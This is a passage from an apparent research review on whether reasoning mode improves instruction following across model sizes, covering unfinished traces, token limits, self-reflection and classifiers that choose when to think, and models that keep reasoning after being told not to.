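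To find out why, Lin and Huang ran each model ten times per question and kept the questions that the larger model solved at least six more times than the smaller one. That left 115 questions for Qwen3 and 106 for GPT-OSS. They then had Gemini 3 Pro compare pairs of traces and describe what the larger model had done better, and grouped several thousand of these descriptions by meaning.

The most common theme was "constraint-guided reasoning". The larger models more often began by working out what a solution had to satisfy, including unstated conditions, and used these conditions to rule out possibilities and check their steps. The smaller models relied more on trial and error. In programming tasks, the larger models also kept better track of exact sequences and the required output format, which is closer to following instructions.

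If larger models use constraints this well when following instructions, their traces should be more useful, and thinking should help them more. But Lin and Huang's method was bound to favour the larger models, because they selected questions on which the larger model did better, told Gemini which trace was correct, and asked it to explain why. If they had selected questions on which the smaller model did better, Gemini might have described equally convincing strengths in the smaller model.

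The constraints were also mostly conditions within a problem, such as a conserved quantity in chemistry, rather than a user's rules about the answer. The study didn't run the models with thinking off, so the larger models may have the same advantage when they answer directly. In that case, the effect of thinking might not depend on model size.

### Thinking that never finishes

Some very small models fail in a simpler way, because they never stop thinking and so never answer. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) repeatedly gave Qwen3.5-0.8B four easy mathematics prompts with thinking on. The model hit an 8,192-token limit in 48 of 64 attempts and a 32,768-token limit in 101 of 256. With thinking off and a lower temperature, none of 256 attempts reached the larger limit. In *Steering Out of the Loop* (2026), the same model never finished 842 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version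 of MMLU.

These tests measure mathematical ability rather than instruction following, but they are relevant because a model that never reaches an answer can't meet the constraints on that answer.

Larger Qwen3.5 models fail to finish their answers less often, at least up to 4B. *You Only Think Once* (2026) tested three sizes on mathematics and logic problems with images. The 0.8B model wrote an average of 17,300 tokens per problem, the 2B model 13,600 and the 4B model 9,100. The two smaller models often failed to finish, while the 4B model finished reliably. On one benchmark, a method that works partly by getting answers to problems the models would otherwise leave unfinished raised scores by about 17 points at 0.8B and 2B but only 5 at 4B.

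Failing to finish an answer is also different from being unable to reason. In *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026), Qwen3.5-2B left 161 of 500 mathematics problems unfinished, but 97.6% of the answers it finished were correct. Counting unfinished answers as wrong gives it a score of about 66%. That score alone might make the model look much worse at mathematics than it is, although the problems it finished were probably easier on average.

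Size is only part of the explanation. In a trial run for *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B hit a limit of 30,720 tokens in 83% of its outputs, while the slightly smaller Qwen3-8B did so in 1.4%. Training or settings must account for most of that gap. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also reports that Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B sometimes think without end, while larger models in both families stop more reliably. It suggests, without testing the idea, that the smallest models had too little reinforcement learning on their own outputs.

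A short token limit can also cut off a model that would otherwise have finished. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B solved about 1% of a set of mathematics problems with a limit of roughly 4,000 tokens, 39% with 16,000 and 78% with 64,000. Testing only at 4,000 tokens would make the model seem almost unable to solve these problems.

At least one study connects this problem to instruction following. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) turned thinking on in Qwen3 models but kept the token limit it had used for direct answers. Scores often fell on three of six benchmarks, most of all on IFEval. The paper attributes this mainly to the models running out of tokens before reaching an answer. This makes it more plausible that unfinished traces contributed to Qwen3's losses in Senthil Kumar's experiment, where 7% of the constraints lacked a valid trace.

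### Which mechanisms would make size matter

Unfinished thinking could produce exactly the claimed pattern, even if thinking were equally useful at every size. Suppose thinking adds 3 points whenever a model finishes its trace, and the small model fails to finish on 8% of prompts, chosen at random:

| | Thinking off | Thinking on, finished traces only | Unfinished | Thinking on, all prompts | Thinking effect |
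|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60 | 63 | 8% | 58 | −2 |
| Large model | 80 | 83 | 0% | 83 | +3 |

In this invented example, a little unfinished thinking is enough to produce a size interaction of +5 points, so thinking seems to help the large model and harm the small one. A higher token limit or better training in when to stop could remove the difference without making the small model better at reasoning about constraints. But unfinished thinking alone can't explain a gain in the large model, which also requires thinking to help when it finishes.

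Better reasoning about constraints could produce that gain, and it would favour large models even when every reasoning trace finishes. But it can't be the only cause, because the smallest Hunyuan model gained the most from thinking on planning constraints, and the smaller judges gained more in *Multi-Crit*. A large model may therefore reason better and still gain less.

Distraction and distance are poor explanations for why thinking would help large models but not small ones, since both would harm models of any size. They would harm small models more only if those models lost track of constraints more easily or wrote longer traces. Longer traces are plausible, given how much longer the smallest Qwen3.5 models think. Even then, distraction and distance wouldn't explain why large models gain from thinking, only why small ones lose more.

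A failure to carry out plans would fit the claim if larger models were better at turning plans into answers. One could test this by giving models of several sizes the same correct plan and checking whether their answers follow it. Unlike the relevance scores, this test would separate carrying out a plan from making one.

The effect of unfinished thinking is easier to check. Researchers could raise the token limit for each model size until the share of thinking traces that finish stops increasing. Dropping the unfinished answers would not be enough, because models are more likely to get stuck on difficult prompts, and the small model would then face an easier test.

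## Deciding when a model should think

Thinking improves some of a model's answers and worsens others, so it might work best when used only on the requests that need it. That requires a way to pick those requests and a model that obeys when told not to think, and both are hard to achieve. In the main experiment on selective thinking, most of the improvement came from thinking less often. One remedy, having the model check its own draft, worked better in larger models on simple instructions but not on complex ones.

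### Four remedies compared with direct answers

Li and colleagues tried four ways to repair the damage that step-by-step prompting had done:

- **Worked examples.** The prompt includes three or four requests on which reasoning had led to failures, each with a hand-corrected trace and answer.
- **Self-reflection.** The model reasons and drafts an answer. A second prompt then shows it the request, its reasoning and the draft, and tells it to check every constraint. It repeats the draft word for word if it finds no fault, and otherwise revises it.
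- **The model chooses.** The model reads the request and replies yes or no to whether reasoning would help.
- **A classifier chooses.** A separate 7B model predicts from the request whether reasoning will raise the score. Each tested model needs its own classifier.

Li and colleagues report most gains relative to step-by-step prompting, but a user can also choose not to ask for reasoning. The table therefore shows how many points each remedy's IFEval score is above or below the same model's score when it answers directly.

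| Model | Worked examples | Self-reflection | Model chooses | Classifier chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −35.9 | −14.1 | −3.3 | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −15.8 | −9.3 | −3.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 1.5B | +5.2 | +3.2 | −2.9 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −33.2 | −5.5 | −8.5 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.2 | +10.7 | −3.9 | +5.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 7B | −0.8 | +5.5 | −4.7 | −0.8 |
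| Llama 3 8B | −38.4 | −10.1 | −16.2 | −5.5 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | −21.0 | +2.6 | −19.9 | +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −41.1 | −1.3 | −8.3 | −2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 0.0 | +3.1 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −6.7 | −5.2 | −6.1 | −1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.9 | +1.1 | −4.6 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −1.3 | +1.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Self-reflection beat direct answers in seven of the 13 models. The classifier did so in three, worked examples in two, and the model's own choice in one, by a tenth of a point.

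Worked examples lowered every Llama model's IFEval score by more than 30 points, and the 70B model's score fell the most. But on ComplexBench, the 70B model scored 66.8 with examples, the same as when it answered directly. The particular examples or format used for IFEval probably caused the drop at every model size.

Larger models were no better at choosing when to think. On IFEval, the 3B, 8B and 70B Llama models scored exactly the same as with step-by-step prompting, which suggests that they chose to think on nearly every request. The 1B model regained 5.0 of the 8.3 points it had lost with step-by-step prompting. Li and colleagues found that models usually recognized the cases where reasoning helped, but also chose it in many cases where it didn't. Mixtral scored 33.1, far below both its direct and step-by-step scores, so a fault in the set-up seems more likely than bad choices.

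Ten of the 13 models did worse on IFEval with the classifier than with no reasoning. Some of those differences are too small to mean much, because Li and colleagues trained the classifier on half the prompts and tested it only on the other half. Qwen2.5-7B is the only model that clearly seems to have benefited from choosing when to reason. The classifier looks much better when compared with step-by-step prompting, and they recommend it as the most consistent remedy.

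The classifiers were right on 75% to 92% of the validation examples, but a classifier can be this accurate without detecting when reasoning helps. The correct label is "yes" only when reasoning raises the score, and ties count as "no". If reasoning helps on 10% of requests, a classifier that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time.

On ComplexBench, both methods of choosing when to reason brought models from 1B to 671B parameters back to within about a point of their scores when answering directly. When the model chose for itself, Llama 3.2 1B rose from 26.0 to 36.2 and Llama 3.1 70B from 60.2 to 66.7, but their direct scores were already 36.0 and 66.8. A user could get about the same scores by not asking the model to reason.

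### Checking a draft seems to favour larger models

Self-reflection on IFEval comes closer to the claim about size than any other result from Li and colleagues. Compared with step-by-step prompting, the scores changed as follows:

| Model | Step by step → after reflection | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40.7 → 34.9 | −5.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.9 → 64.9 | +3.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.0 → 65.1 | +6.1 |
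| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.3 → 84.3 | +7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.6 → 26.6 | −5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.7 → 74.3 | +16.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.2 → 92.1 | +1.9 |

Thinking before answering lowered the score of the smallest model in both the Llama and Qwen families and raised the scores of the larger ones. The change in score was 12.8 points higher for the 70B Llama model than for the 1B model, and 21.6 points higher for the larger Qwen model than for the smaller one. Li and colleagues suggest that weaker models are less able to criticize and improve their own answers.

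There are exceptions. The 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 13.7 to 20.0, so a small model can benefit. Its training on long reasoning traces may have taught it to check its work, although its very low starting score also left a lot of room to improve. Mixtral lost 0.8 points. Llama 3.1 70B gained 7.0 points over step-by-step prompting but still scored slightly below its direct answers, so reflection recovered most of the points that step-by-step prompting had lost.

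Small models might also lose points through copying mistakes, even when their judgement is right. A model that has already written a correct answer must copy it exactly under the right one of three labels. One could test whether copying is the problem by keeping the original draft whenever the model approves it, instead of asking for a copy.

Reflection also differs from thinking before an answer because the model gets a second attempt and sees the request again just before that attempt. Li and colleagues didn't test reflection on a draft written without reasoning. That test would show whether the first round of thinking contributed anything.

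The pattern mostly disappears on ComplexBench, where reflection lowered the scores of ten of 14 models. DeepSeek-V3 lost 5.9 points, compared with 2.3 for Llama 3.2 1B. Llama 3.1 70B gained 1.7 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 0.8, but both remained below their direct scores. The distilled 1.5B model gained 3.8. If large models benefited because they could handle complicated requirements, their advantage should have been clearer on this benchmark than on IFEval.

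### Repeating the constraints has a price

Restating the constraints at the end of the trace is a cheaper remedy, but on MathIF it cost correct answers. With 420 problems, the trade-off was very different in the two models for which Fu and colleagues give full results:

| Model | More responses meeting every constraint | Fewer problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 1.5B | 19 | 39 |
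| Qwen3-32B | 65 | 26 |

The small model lost about two correct solutions for each extra compliant response, while the large model lost 0.4.

Users want responses that are both correct and compliant. Fu and colleagues found that such responses were relatively rare in four models of up to 8B parameters, but they don't report how repeating the constraints affected how often they occurred. If correctness and compliance were independent, repeating the constraints would have lowered the share of such responses from 5.4% to 4.8% in the 1.5B model and raised it from 30.7% to 37.8% in the 32B model. These estimates are rough because correctness and compliance probably aren't independent, and the models differ in training as well as size.

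The reminder may do less harm when the task has no separate problem to solve. For example, writing an invitation without commas involves no numerical answer that the reminder could make wrong. But nobody has tested this on IFEval with models of several sizes.

### The most a perfect chooser could gain

Better ways of choosing could still be worth developing, depending on how much there is to gain. The published results of Senthil Kumar allow an upper limit, though the calculation is this report's own. A perfect chooser would keep every direct answer that passes and turn thinking on for every prompt where only the thinking answer passes:

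best possible score = score with thinking off + share of prompts helped by thinking

For Qwen3-1.7B, this limit is 62.5 + 8.3, or about 70.8%. The table compares the limit with the better of the two fixed settings, which is thinking off for Qwen3 and thinking on (or a tie) for Hunyuan. The gains are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model | Better fixed setting | Perfect chooser | Possible gain |
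|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5 | 70.8 | +8.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.0 | 78.6 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 80.2 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5 | 81.3 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.2 | 80.8 | +4.6 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 49.7 | 61.2 | +11.5 |
| Hunyuan-4B | 64.7 | 73.9 | +9.2 |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.4 | 75.2 | +11.8 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 72.5 | 81.3 | +8.9 |

The possible gains from thinking selectively are several times larger than most of the average effects of thinking in these models. In Qwen3 they are also largest for the smallest model, so a small model that does worse with thinking on average could benefit most from choosing when to think.

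But these limits are probably too high, because some flips may be chance. Suppose a prompt is borderline and a model passes it half the time in either mode. Thinking then makes no difference, yet a chooser that always picks the better of two independent answers passes 75% of the time, because it has two attempts. If smaller models have more borderline answers, this would inflate their limits the most. A fair comparison would calculate the same limit from two direct answers, perhaps to slightly reworded prompts.

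When a program can check the constraints, users can ask for a direct answer, check it, and turn thinking on only if it fails, without having to predict whether thinking will help. On these results, this would match the perfect chooser's score, and Qwen3-14B would think on only 23.5% of the prompts. A second direct attempt might do nearly as well with fewer tokens.

For constraints such as tone, which no simple program can check, the decision about whether to think has to come before the answer. A rule based on the type of constraint would be a natural start, because thinking tends to help with planning constraints and hurt with precision constraints. The rule can't settle every case, since a request for 300 words without commas contains both types.

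### Models that think when told not to

Choosing correctly whether a model should think helps only if the model follows that choice. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. They turned thinking off or set it to its lowest level, and in a stricter condition also added the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." A judge model then checked for at least one visible step of reasoning before the answer, and it agreed with human annotators 98.8% of the time.

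The table gives the percentage of responses from three Qwen3 models that contain visible reasoning, first with thinking off and then with the strict instruction added.

| Type of question | 4B | 32B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1.3 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 12.2 → 0.0 |
| Multiple choice | 49.3 → 7.1 | 37.1 → 0.7 | 68.7 → 27.0 |
| Open-ended | 99.9 → 97.8 | 99.6 → 56.7 | 99.7 → 98.9 |

An order not to reason is itself an instruction, and the largest model was not the best at following it. On open-ended questions, the 32B model obeyed nearly half the time, while the 4B and 235B models almost always disobeyed. Size may not be the only cause of these differences, because Lei and colleagues ran the 4B and 32B models themselves, with a much lower token limit, and accessed the 235B model through a provider.

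Models that kept reasoning despite the strict instruction often stayed accurate. The open-ended questions were mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the 32B model's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 44.4% under the strict instruction as it began giving answers without reasoning. The 4B and 235B models kept reasoning, and their accuracy stayed at about 90% and 96%. GPT-5.4 followed the instruction almost perfectly and lost 22.7 points.

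Size mattered more when Lei and colleagues wrote the opening words of the answer, so that the model had to answer before reasoning. On open-ended questions, the 4B model still reasoned afterwards in 98.9% of its responses, compared with 11.3% for the 32B and 4.9% for the 235B. Accuracy on these first answers was poor at every size, but rose from 18.6% for the 4B to 33.6% for the 32B and 40.7% for the 235B.

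Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, tried to skip the trace by filling it in advance with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." They counted a response as still thinking if it showed deliberation, such as checking a result or changing approach. The percentages were:

| Problems | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 14B |
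|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 26.5 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| MATH500 (harder) | 76.4 | 16.8 | 50.8 |
| AIME 2024 (hardest, 30 problems) | 93.3 | 60.0 | 86.7 |

All three models thought more often on harder problems, but the two 32B models differed widely, so training appears to matter here too. Zhu and colleagues tested no model smaller than 14B. They report far lower percentages for Qwen3-32B than *Thinking Inertia* does, partly because *Thinking Inertia* counts a short calculation without any checking as reasoning and they do not.

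A model that overrode the instruction could still save tokens. On the 30 GSM8K problems where Qwen3-32B kept thinking, it was as accurate as in its normal thinking mode, while its average output fell from 4,104 tokens to 735. The distilled 14B model didn't keep its accuracy.

Even a classifier that accurately predicts when a model should think can have little effect, because the model may think anyway. In *Learning When to Think* (2026), a classifier sent some image questions to an 8B thinking-only model with a prompt for a direct answer. Only 18.4% of the responses were direct, meaning they had no reasoning marker and at most 30 tokens. Switching between two separately trained models would avoid this problem but require running both.

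All these tests use questions with a correct answer, mostly in mathematics or general knowledge, so models may follow the "off" setting more often on IFEval. Still, anyone who compares the two modes should read some of the "off" responses to check that thinking stopped.

### What to test before turning thinking on

Senthil Kumar advises users to check each type of constraint on examples from their own task. Above all, users need to find out whether their typical requests contain mostly planning or mostly precision constraints. Requests that go against a model's usual behavior need their own examples.

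Familiar problems with one condition changed are also worth testing. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model that read "permanently infertile" rabbits as temporarily infertile, which turned a trivial puzzle back into the famous one about breeding rabbits. On two sets of altered mathematics problems whose new condition the models had recognized, the reasoning model QwQ-32B solved 49% and 48%, while the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B solved 59% and 56%. The gaps are about as large as the margins of error, and the models have different weights, so thinking may not be the cause.

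How strictly to score the test depends on how much harm a stray error would do. If a person will read the answer, an opening line such as "Here is your summary" does little harm, so loose scoring is reasonable. If another program will read it, the same line may make the whole output useless, so strict scoring is right. Users can sometimes avoid the risk by having ordinary software, rather than the model, add the closing phrase or the quotation marks.

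A useful test needs more than a handful of prompts. If 12% of 200 prompts pass in one mode and fail in the other, the standard error of the thinking effect is about 2.4 points, which is small enough to detect a change of 5 points but not one of 2. The token limit should be high enough for the model to finish reasoning, and each mode should use the developer's recommended settings.

Then there is the cost in tokens. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes systems that predict the benefit of thinking for each request and turn it on only when the benefit exceeds a threshold or fits a budget. A user can make a similar calculation for a whole task:

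extra tokens per additional success = extra tokens per request ÷ thinking effect as a fraction

Suppose direct answers take 300 tokens and pass 75% of the time, while answers with thinking take 1,500 tokens and pass 80% of the time. Thinking then uses 1,200 ÷ 0.05, or 24,000, extra tokens for each additional success. If a program can check the answers, the model could think only after a direct answer fails. This would use an average of 675 tokens per request instead of 1,500, and would pass at least as often if the retries gave the same answers as thinking from the start.
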